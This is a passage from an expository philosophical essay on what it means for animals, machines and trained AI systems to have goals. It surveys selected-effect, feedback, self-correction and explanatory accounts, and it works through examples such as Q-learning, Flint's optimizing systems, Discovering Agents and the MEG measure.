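Nissen's last criticism concerns impossible goals. Suppose an inventor tries to build a perpetual motion machine with magnets. The magnets don't tend to bring about perpetual motion, because nothing does. Wright allowed looser relations than "tends to bring about", such as "is required to bring about", but the magnets aren't required either, since the inventor could have tried springs. Millikan notes that Wright may even have to include behaviour that someone could easily mistake for a way of bringing about the goal. In that case, the mistaken belief explains the behaviour, rather than any tendency to bring about the goal.

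Millikan objects instead that Wright's "because" isn't historical. When what an animal is disposed to do correlates strongly with what tends to lead to G, Wright infers that the behaviour occurs because it leads to G. Millikan thinks any threshold for how strong the correlation must be would be arbitrary. Looking to history avoids this problem. It also removes the backward causation, since earlier crouches led to earlier catches, which explain why cats crouch now.

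However, this makes the goal of a behaviour the same as its function. Millikan accepts this and offers the definition of proper function as a definition of purpose too. But then the plankton's purpose is safety, or whatever the benefit was, and we lose the distinction between goal and function that Wright's experiment with artificial light was supposed to reveal. Keeping that distinction requires an account of goals that isn't just an account of functions.

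### A duplicate with no history

Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical duplicate of him. This creature, Swampman, behaves just as Davidson would have. On the selected-effect account, the thing in Swampman's chest isn't for pumping blood, because it isn't a copy of any earlier heart and nothing with a function produced it. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, since a doctor who examined both men would find no difference. *Making AI Intelligible* mentions that, on theories that base mental content on selected functions, such a creature's states would also have no content.

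Millikan discusses a duplicate of this kind and accepts the conclusion. Fool's gold looks like gold even to people who know what "gold" means, but it isn't gold. In the same way, the duplicate's heart has all the usual marks of a purpose without having one. These marks are reliable in practice because nothing as complicated as a person has ever come about without the right history. Millikan adds that no part of the duplicate could be defective, since no part is supposed to do anything.

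A less fanciful version of the objection concerns new traits. As *Rethinking Biological Functions* points out, a new trait may help a bacterium survive straight away, but on this account it has no function until selection has acted on it. This doesn't seem like a serious problem, because the first bacterium to have the trait was lucky, and the account was meant to distinguish luck from function.

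It is harder to accept the same reply about goals. If Swampman wants coffee, finds the road closed and takes another street, we would predict and explain this exactly as we would for Davidson. It seems false to say that he isn't trying to get coffee, whereas saying that his heart has no function is only a slightly odd use of a technical term. The same problem arises for software. A copy of a trained network has a history because it is a copy. If a random number generator happened to produce the same network, it would have no such history but would act in exactly the same way, so the difference doesn't matter for predicting what the network will do next.

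### What training gives a network

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) describes how training affects AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity inside the network may be correlated with pictures of pandas. Training tends to preserve the settings through which this pattern leads to the answer "panda", because that answer is correct. The pattern seems to be there because of what it does, so its function would be to indicate pandas. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) similarly argues that the training of language models is enough like selection to satisfy theories of representation that require selection.

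Whether this is right depends on the version of the account. Garson denies that *Hebb's rule*, by which neurons that often fire together become more strongly connected, creates new functions by itself, because it involves no competition. Ordinary training gradually adjusts the numbers in one network, with no rival networks to discard, so a strict reading of Garson's theory may not give the panda pattern a function. But Wright's original conditions don't require competition, and the training algorithm does change each number according to its effect on the loss. Millikan's second route is also available, because engineers built the training algorithm to produce networks that label images. Training therefore seems able to give functions to a network's parts, though not every version of the theory supports this conclusion in the same way.

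*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that present use matters more than training history. People may use a chatbot to answer factual questions even though it was trained to predict the next word. On this view, answering questions is the chatbot's function, and each part that helps it do so has the function of making that contribution, even if the engineers don't know about the part. Ancient Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking, and forming those plates was the minerals' function even though no Roman had heard of them. Researchers who study a network's parts usually want to know how the parts help with the tasks people now use the network for, and this view is closer to that interest than one based on training history. But it makes the function depend on the users, so the same network can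 get a new function without any change in what it does.

Having a function doesn't give a network a goal. AlexNet has the function of classifying images, but Butlin denies that it pursues anything, just as the heart has a function and isn't an agent. Butlin also argues that goals need a particular kind of history, which reinforcement learning can provide. AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training only compares each answer with the correct one. In reinforcement learning, an action affects the situations that follow, and the learning method can favour an action because of what it makes possible later.

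One such method is *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much total reward will follow from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a),$$

where $R$ is the reward just received, $Q(s',a')$ is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later reward. Suppose the maze agent learns in this way, with all its estimates at 0 and $\gamma = 0.9$, and corrects each estimate by the full amount. When it first steps through a door, it receives 1, and the estimate for that last step rises to 1. On the next run, the step before earns no reward, but its estimate rises to $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ because of where it leads. The agent comes to take the earlier step as a means to something later. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour, and takes it to be what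 makes reinforcement learning systems agents.

This is a plausible reason for saying that the maze agent has some goal and AlexNet has none, but it is less helpful for deciding which goal the agent has. Suppose the agent learned to approach red things, and that training preserved this habit because red things were always doors. The habit's function, judged by this history, is to reach doors, so the habit is failing when the agent heads for the red cushion. But if we judge the agent's goal by its behaviour, the goal is to reach the cushion, and the agent is about to achieve it.

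## Goals as patterns of self-correcting behaviour

Suppose someone moves the maze agent to another corridor on its way to the red cushion, and it heads for the cushion from there. If someone blocks that corridor, it takes another route. On the third account, this self-correction is enough to make the cushion the agent's goal, whatever the agent is made of and however it came about. Swampman can therefore have goals, and so can a network produced by a random number generator.

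### The torpedo and the clock

The best-known early version of this account came out of wartime engineering. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had worked on systems for aiming anti-aircraft guns, as *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback devices, recounts. Together with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they wanted to describe animals and machines in the same terms. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, look only at what goes into a thing and what comes out of it, and leave aside how it works inside. They count any change in a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour, and then divide behaviour up:

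- It is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, and passive otherwise. A thrown stone's flight is passive.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and random otherwise. A goal is a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.
- Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal change it while it is under way.
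- Behaviour with feedback is predictive if it anticipates where the goal is going. A cat runs to where the mouse will be, while an amoeba just follows whatever it is reacting to.

A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful because its movements lead to a final condition, contact with a ship. A clock is designed for a purpose and moves in an orderly way, but it isn't purposeful, because its movement leads to no final condition. If a current pushes the torpedo off course, it turns back towards the ship, whereas an ordinary clock set ten minutes ahead stays ten minutes ahead. A gun isn't purposeful either. People can use it for a purpose, but they can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal isn't part of how it works.

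*Negative feedback* brings the torpedo back: the size of the remaining error controls what the system does next, in a way that reduces the error. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold, and the resulting warmth makes it turn the heating off. In positive feedback, the output adds to the input, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

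Behaviour can be purposeful without being corrected along the way. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that signals from its eyes probably couldn't reach its muscles in time to alter the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues nevertheless write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, because some signal from the goal has to direct the behaviour at some point. The snake, for example, has to see the frog before it strikes. But this stretches the term "negative feedback", because seeing a frog and then striking corrects no error. According to Okasha, Mayr held that feedback only makes goal-directed processes more precise, and the snake example seems to support this view.

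Feedback can also make a machine miss its target. A machine that follows a moving light may turn too far, leaving the light well off to its other side. It then gets a stronger signal to turn back and overshoots by more each time, until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

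"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" kept the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour with feedback, but dropped the idea that a future event causes a present one. A homing torpedo turns because of signals that have already reached it, not because of the later explosion.

### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought these definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also noted that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation", and that two things are ordinarily correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. He doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

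The objection about the still object is weak, because the object supplies no energy and is therefore classed as passive. The objection about correlation is more serious. A firework rocket supplies its own energy, and when it lands on a shed it ends up in a definite spatial relation to the shed. The definition of a goal doesn't exclude the shed, so only the phrase "may interpret" could rule it out.

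Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), complained that Taylor emphatically objected to nearly everything in the original paper. Their main example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, is a car that follows a man along a road, clearly to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a human driver. If the man jumped aside and the car swerved after him, we would draw the same conclusion whether or not the car had a driver.

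They also answered the worry about human purposes by pointing out that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions (reported in Tugby, 2024, *The property of goal-directedness*). What the weapon pursues then depends on how it operates, so we can't infer it from the designer's purpose.

The car example also suggests why the rocket does not seem purposeful: it would not have followed the shed if the shed had been somewhere else. But the 1943 definition mentions only the condition that the thing reaches, not what it would have done in other circumstances. Taylor accepted that the reply made their position clearer, but still thought that they had left fundamental questions unanswered. He proposed an account of purpose based on desires and beliefs, including unconscious ones.

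### Blood, and a marble in a bowl

The philosopher Ernest Nagel made the appeal to other circumstances explicit. He held that being goal-directed is a property that a system has because of how its parts are organised, and described it mainly by two features, which Tugby defines as follows:

- *Plasticity*: the system achieves the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
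- *Persistence*: if a disturbance within a certain range occurs, the system makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system made no such changes.

Nagel's main example is the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90 per cent. After someone drinks a lot of water, the kidneys produce more urine, and after heavy sweating they produce less. The level is plastic because it returns to normal from above and from below, and persistent because the body compensates for hot weather, salty food and long walks. The kidneys can't intend this and the person doesn't have to, which Nagel saw as an advantage over views that tie goals to intentions.

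A marble in a bowl also seems to have both features. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side, and it returns if pushed away. Nagel didn't want to say that the marble has a goal, because it is only doing what simple physical laws require. He therefore added a third condition, *orthogonality*, which he took from the earlier theorist Gerd Sommerhoff. Okasha calls this condition somewhat obscure.

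The idea is roughly that the disturbance and the compensation must be able to vary independently. When someone pushes the marble two centimetres up the side, its weight and the slope determine the force that pulls it back, so the marble can't be in that position without being subject to that force. A kidney, by contrast, could keep working at the same rate however watery the blood became, and some diseased kidneys do. In a healthy body, the kidney's rate matches the state of the blood only because a mechanism connects them.

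This is hard to make precise, because healthy kidneys also obey physical laws. Given the hormones in the blood and everything else about the body, the state of the blood determines the kidneys' response as strictly as the marble's position determines the force on it. The state of the blood and the kidneys' response can vary independently only if we can change the mechanism that connects them. But then we could also flatten the bowl, and the marble would stay where we put it. Nagel needs some reason for treating hormones as part of a mechanism and the shape of the bowl as part of the physics.

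The 1943 classification excludes the marble more simply, because gravity supplies the energy and the marble's behaviour is therefore passive. But Rosenblueth and colleagues also classify a bird's soaring flight as passive, so the classification also excludes a vulture soaring towards a carcass, which surely has a goal.

### Target sets and basins

A more recent definition includes the marble. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of arrangements, the *target configuration set*, from a larger set, the *basin of attraction*. The system must also keep moving towards the same target set when something perturbs it along the way. A reader reviewing the essay points out that this last condition is redundant, because a system that is still in the basin after a perturbation will, by the definition of a basin, still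 move towards the target.

One of Flint's examples is a program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with the estimate $x = 1$ and repeatedly makes a small change that lowers $(x^2-2)^2$, which is zero when $x$ is $\sqrt{2}$:

$$x \leftarrow x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2 - 2).$$

The first step changes the estimate from 1 to 1.004. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, later steps bring it back towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a central variable like this.

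The program's basin is smaller than Flint's description of it, which includes any number the computer can store. From −1 the program goes to $-\sqrt{2}$, and at 0 it stops. From 100 the first step is so large that the estimate jumps to about −3,900, and each later step takes it further away, like the machine that overshoots the light. This fits Flint's general point that every basin is limited.

A ball in a valley meets Flint's definition of an optimizing system, with the bottom of the valley as the target. A satellite doesn't, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system withstand more kinds of disturbance, so Flint considers it a stronger optimizing system. For example, if someone builds a barrier halfway down, gravity alone leaves the ball stuck behind it, but the robot can lift the ball over. Nagel looked for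 a condition that separates the blood from the marble, but Flint sees a continuous scale with the marble near the weak end.

Flint and Nagel disagree less than this suggests, because Flint isn't defining goals. Flint's optimizing systems include trees as well as goal-directed agents, and Flint doesn't claim that a ball has the bottom of the valley as its goal. *Defining optimization* uses the phrase "boring optimization" for simple systems like the ball. Most attempts to define optimization include such systems, even though people are usually interested in optimization that is surprising or impressive.

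The definition also applies to a whole system rather than to a part that acts on the rest. In Filan's liver example, Flint treats the person working to earn money, together with the surrounding economy, as an optimizing system, and the liver as a necessary part of it. He thinks there is no general answer to which part "does" the optimizing, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The bottle cap does not meet the definition because it does nothing to bring back a water molecule that is already outside the bottle.

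Flint also describes a property that could replace Nagel's third condition. A system is *retargetable* if a tiny physical change would give it a different target without making it less robust. Changing a few memory cells in the robot would make it take the ball somewhere else and still overcome obstacles, but no tiny change to the ball and valley would do this. Similarly, turning a thermostat's dial gives the heating system a new target, but the marble would need a different bowl. Flint treats retargetability as a matter of degree, so it wouldn't sharply divide goal-directed systems from others. But it is easier to test than orthogonality. It would also exclude the marble and count the regulation of the blood as goal-directed, if a small change in the body's hormone control would shift the level that the kidneys maintain.

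### When the heater cools the room

The review of Flint's essay also objects that an agent must be able to steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to make a profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it wouldn't be a different size if the pipe were wider.

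They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

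so going left would give it 0.3. If an experimenter lowers $q$ to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has had enough trials to learn this goes left. Lowering $p$ to 0.25 has the same effect, because the best way to reach the right-hand square is then to choose left and slip.

So the mouse adapts both to the ice, which affects where it ends up, and to the position of the cheese. To find out whether it wants the cheese or the right-hand square, the experimenter can break the connection between them, for example by handing out cheese at random wherever the mouse goes. A mouse that only wants cheese then has no reason to adjust to the ice, while one that wants to be in the right-hand square for its own sake would keep adjusting. Kenton and colleagues turn this into a general procedure and prove that it identifies decisions and goals correctly under certain assumptions, for instance that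 agents always choose the best policy and can respond to each change. They also assume that no two agents share a goal. When a person and a robot do share one, the procedure wrongly treats them as a single agent.

The thermostat shows how demanding this definition is. Suppose the dial is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, so the thermostat has switched the heater on. Someone then rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The temperature falls, and the thermostat leaves the heater on because the room is still below 20. The feedback that used to correct errors now makes them larger. The thermostat responds to the temperature but can't adapt when its switch has a different effect. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent.

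But if the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a thermostat that switches it on when the room is too warm. So the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, and counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but generally not the finished policy, because nothing updates it any more. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever creates them.

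Suppose the maze agent has finished training and someone swaps its controls, so that "left" moves it right. It presses the same buttons as before and ends up against a wall. On this definition, the trained system isn't an agent and has no goal, even though with its normal controls it reaches the cushion from any corridor and by any route, as Nagel's two features require. If we include the training process, the combined system does adapt, but it adapts to how reward is earned, and the reward comes from doors. Neither way of drawing the boundary implies that the system pursues red things, which is what people who watch it among the blue doors would want to say.

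Kenton and colleagues mainly want to know what a training setup will lead a system to influence, so it makes sense for their definition to include training. The definition is less useful for describing a finished system that can't learn. But some finished systems can still take in new information about their actions. If a trained program acts differently once it is told that the controls are reversed, it adapts in the relevant sense without further training.

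### Goals that nothing reaches

A salmon returns from the sea to the stream where it hatched. If the stream has dried up, the salmon still seems to be trying to get there, but there is no stream for it to be related to, and no signals from the stream can correct its course. Okasha thinks this undermines any attempt to define goals by feedback alone. The philosopher Franz Brentano held that only mental phenomena have objects that needn't exist. Looking for something is an example. *Intentional Inexistence* explains that Diogenes could have looked for an honest man even if there were none. A torpedo can't hit a ship that doesn't exist, so seeking can't be modelled on a relation like hitting.

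A similar problem arises when the object exists but the system never reaches it. The machine that always overshoots the light was supposed to count as purposeful, but if we attribute goals on the basis of past successes, it has no goal.

The natural reply is to define the goal by what the system would do. If the stream had been running, the salmon would have reached it. Tugby thinks this is probably the best option for people who want to define goals by behaviour, but argues that exact versions of it fail. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which no mouse ever comes. We might say that the cat is after a mouse because it would catch one if one appeared. But suppose that, if a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would immediately offer it something tastier and it would lose interest in the mouse. Then the cat would not catch the mouse, even though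 it is after one while it waits.

We could add that the cat's inner state must stay the same for long enough. This doesn't help with a bird of prey that tries to kill but always misses slightly and only wounds its prey. Its inner state doesn't change, yet what it would do suggests that its goal is to wound. We could instead say that the system would succeed if there were no obstacles. But if an obstacle is anything that prevents success, this condition is trivially true.

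Philosophers ran into the same difficulties when they tried to define words like "fragile" by what would happen if someone struck the object. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property that explains how a system would behave, rather than just the fact that it would behave that way. Accepting this would mean giving up the claim that a goal is only a pattern of behaviour. However, people often test whether things are fragile without an exact definition, and they could use self-correction as a test for goals in the same way.

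Even the rough test gives little help in some cases. An inventor may try to build a perpetual motion machine, though no circumstances would allow it to work. People also give up easily, and someone who really wants to unlock a door may walk away if the lock looks too difficult. Okasha argues that persistence and plasticity don't describe all human behaviour, and that we call human actions goal-directed because they come from a mental representation of a goal.

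### Several end states that fit

Even a system that succeeds every time usually produces several results at once. A working thermostat keeps both the room and its own sensor at 20 degrees, and both results are plastic and persistent. Okasha concludes that behaviour leaves the goal heavily underdetermined. The same problem affects attempts to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour.

Some of these ties are easy to break. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat, the sensor warms up and the heating goes off. The heating then stays off while the sensor is warm enough, even as the room gets cold, so if the thermostat has a goal at all, the goal concerns the sensor's temperature. Artificial light can break the tie for Wright's plankton in the same way.

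Scheffler's cat, crouching at a mousehole, is a harder case. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so judging by what it would do, cream seems to be as much the goal of its crouching as a mouse is. The test from *Discovering Agents* helps distinguish the two. The cat would presumably stop crouching at the hole if it learned that this no longer led to mice. Crouching there never led to cream, so there is no such effect to remove. The cat may well have a lasting interest in cream, but that interest doesn't explain why it is at the mousehole.

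The same test works for the button and the lamp, the two goals that training could not distinguish. If we disconnect the lamp and let the agent learn that the button no longer works, an agent whose goal is light will stop pressing the button, while an agent whose goal is to press buttons will continue. The test improves on plasticity and persistence because it can separate a means from an end even when one always leads to the other. But it requires an agent that can learn about the change and an experimenter who has thought of both possible goals. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can identify only variables that someone has put into the model as goals. If the model of the mouse includes its position but leaves out the cheese, the procedure will identify being in the right-hand square as the mouse's goal.

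## Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

On the fourth account, a system has a goal when supposing that it has one explains or predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. A marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl has no goal on this account, because its weight and the shape of the bowl already predict where it will go. An inventor who keeps buying magnets for a perpetual motion machine does have a goal, even though she will never get the machine, because the easiest way to predict what she will buy next is to suppose that she wants one.

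### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* is to find out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, and then apply the laws of physics. The *design stance* is to assume that the thing will do what it is designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This stops working if someone fills the clock with liquid helium, and then we have to use the physical stance.

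To take the *intentional stance* is to treat the thing as a rational agent. ("Intentional" is a technical term for states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires.) It has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, in the same way.
4. Predict that it will do whatever furthers its goals if its beliefs are true.

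By default, we assume an agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A false belief has to be explained by a special history, such as a lie from a usually honest friend. We assume that people want things like food, comfort and survival, and whatever they believe is the best means to them. We also start by assuming perfect rationality and lower our expectations when we have to.

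Our first guess would probably be that the maze agent's goal is to reach doors, since it was trained on them. This predicts that it will go to the blue door in the new mazes, but it goes to the red cushion. A goal of reaching red things explains its behaviour better, so on this account that is its goal, despite its training.

Dennett thinks that the strategy works on people nearly all the time, and that it also works on chess computers, mammals, fish and even clams, which keep their shells shut until they are "convinced" that the danger has passed. He holds that anything whose behaviour is reliably and extensively predictable in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". But the strategy has to give us predictions that we didn't already have. Saying that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there correctly predicts that it won't move,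 but we already knew that it wouldn't.

A thermostat is close to the borderline of having a goal. We could improve it bit by bit, so that it could see whether people are shivering, work out from the date and place that it is probably cold outside, and order more fuel. Treating it as wanting to keep people warm would become more and more useful, but at no point would it suddenly acquire a real goal. In *Intentional Systems Theory*, Dennett (2007) denies that there is any principled threshold between literally having a goal and merely behaving as if one does.

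*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, offers a reason for treating animals differently from ordinary thermostats. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells. It isn't credible that a single physiological explanation covers all of these cases and nothing else, so we learn something new when we say that the animal wants food in all of them. An ordinary thermostat closes its switch through the same mechanism every time, so that mechanism already covers every case without our adding that the thermostat wants the room to be warm. There could still be borderline cases, because a thermostat could have two mechanisms, or ten.

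### Whether the patterns are real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answers the worry that if having a goal depends on what helps an observer, goals exist only in the observer's mind. He proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a picture with ten rows of ninety dots, where each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, to form five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a few dots are the wrong colour, we can instead send the rule and a list of exceptions. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so listing nine wrong dots takes only about 90 bits. If noise has changed half the dots at random, the rule saves nothing and, by this test, the bars are no longer there, even though the program that printed the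 picture started from them.

He then applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Applying this rule predicts the grid perfectly. But mathematicians have shown that some configuration of cells, perhaps ten trillion of them, would work as a general-purpose computer, which could run a chess program. To predict the program's next move, we could calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks, or we could work out White's best move. The second method is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray cells may wreck the machine, but it takes far less work. We save about as much work when we predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at them.

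Dennett also imagines a Martian who can predict every particle on Earth but has never thought of anyone as wanting anything. A human overhears one side of a phone call and predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating one particular route. Even with perfect physics, it can miss the pattern, because it has no idea why the car would have arrived by other routes as well.

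Two people can find different patterns in the same data, which is a weakness of the compression test. Suppose Brown and Jones each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. They agree on most things, but Brown expects her to order the steak and Jones expects the lobster. Each is sometimes wrong and attributes the errors to noise, and over the years they predict her behaviour equally well. Dennett accepts that there may then be no further fact about which theory describes Ella's real beliefs. This is less realist than Jerry Fodor's view, on which beliefs are structures in the brain, and more realist than Richard Rorty's, on which the pattern exists only in the observer's interpretation. Dennett argues against Rorty that people do well by betting on predictions from beliefs and desires, whereas nobody has got rich by betting on astrology.

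Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to do the interpreting. A short program could presumably read the chess moves off the Game of Life computer, but a program that interpreted rustling leaves as a chess game would have to contain the whole game.

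### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. An observer sees a system's inputs $x$ and outputs $y$, and begins by giving equal probability to two hypotheses. If the system is a device, it follows some rule that maps its past inputs and outputs to its next output. If it is an agent, it chooses its outputs to maximise some utility function. Each hypothesis is a weighted mixture of many specific rules or utility functions. Let $M_d$ and $M_g$ be the probabilities that the device mixture and the agent mixture give to what the system did. By Bayes' rule,

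$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)}.$$

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends on which of six things is in the square ahead and which of the four directions it last moved in. This gives 24 situations and $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. An agent is assumed to know the maze and to have one of the four balloons as its goal. It takes the best step towards that balloon except for occasional mistakes, and the mixture covers every rate of mistakes. The scores below are negative logarithms of the two probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation.

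| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
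| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

For the direct trip to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The triangle that seems to change goals is classified as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals now and then. With a fixed goal, the agent score would be 92.1 and the triangle would be classified as a device. Neither hypothesis predicts the random moves well, because guessing uniformly among four directions would score about 139, which is better than both. The method labels these moves "device" only because it has no third option.

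These results are sensible, but they depend on which goals the observer allows. The triangle that turns at walls looks like a device partly because the list of goals contained only balloons, not "stay near the walls". The agents' mistakes are also random, which is unrealistic. A mediocre chess player who loses to a grandmaster is trying to win, but makes losing moves because they don't see far enough ahead, not because they slip at random.

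A deeper problem is that the device hypothesis can imitate the agent hypothesis. If we allow every computable rule as a device, and give shorter programs more weight, one of the devices is a program that works out what an agent with a certain goal would do and then does it. The device hypothesis can therefore never fall behind the agent hypothesis by more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of the planning part of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs as well, since planning takes a lot of computation. But the agent hypothesis isn't penalised for its planning, so everything may then look like an agent, and they suggest compensating by penalising complicated goals more heavily. Whether a system counts as an agent depends on these choices. They accept this, and call their definition of agency relative because it depends on the observer's knowledge and biases.

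### How much a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the goal hypothesis with a random guess instead of a set of devices. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, starts from a utility function $U$ that the system might be maximising. For every level of average utility that is possible, they find the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as it can be. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) This gives a family of policies, $\Pi_U$, which covers everything from very good to very bad ways of pursuing $U$ without assuming anything else about the system. MEG is the amount by which the best-fitting member of the family predicts the actual policy $\pi$ better than a uniform guess:

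$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

Here $D$ runs over the system's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available for a decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, sees which side the cheese is on, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Let $U$ be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The policies in the family have the form

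$$\pi'(\text{towards}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means a mouse that is better at getting cheese. The best fit is the policy that also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, which has $\beta = \ln 2$. A uniform guess gives each side a probability of 0.5, so

$$\mathrm{MEG} = 0.8 \log_2 \frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \log_2 \frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.54 - 0.26 = 0.28 \text{ bits per move}.$$

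After ten moves, the evidence typically adds up to 2.8 bits, or odds of about 7 to 1 that the mouse is not choosing at random. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit per move, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.28, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score.

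MEG provably gives a system a score of zero for any utility function that the system can't affect. If nothing a mouse does affects the weather, all its policies have the same expected utility for any utility function over the weather. The most random policy with that expected utility is the uniform one, which predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than a uniform guess. A score of zero seems right for the mouse, but less so for a person who dances to bring rain. Someone who takes the intentional stance can say that the dancer wants rain and wrongly believes that dancing causes it. MEG uses the actual effects of actions, so it can't account for the false belief, and the dancer scores zero for rain. The inventor with her magnets would also score zero for perpetual motion.

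Another theorem is that if a system can affect one thing only by way of another, it scores at least as high for the intermediate thing as for the final one. An agent that presses a button to turn on a lamp is therefore at least as goal-directed towards the button as towards the lamp, even if it only cares about light. This is useful because we can find evidence that a system is pursuing something without looking far into the future. But it also means we can't use MEG to tell that the lamp is the end and the button only the means.

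MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a windy grid with a cliff, where the agent had to reach a goal area. The score fell as they mixed in more random moves. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, even though the agents still behaved optimally, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of pursuing a goal. The score stayed high when they searched over other utility functions, because the agents always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares in particular. This is Rajcic and Søgaard's problem of telling a goal from a more specific version of it.

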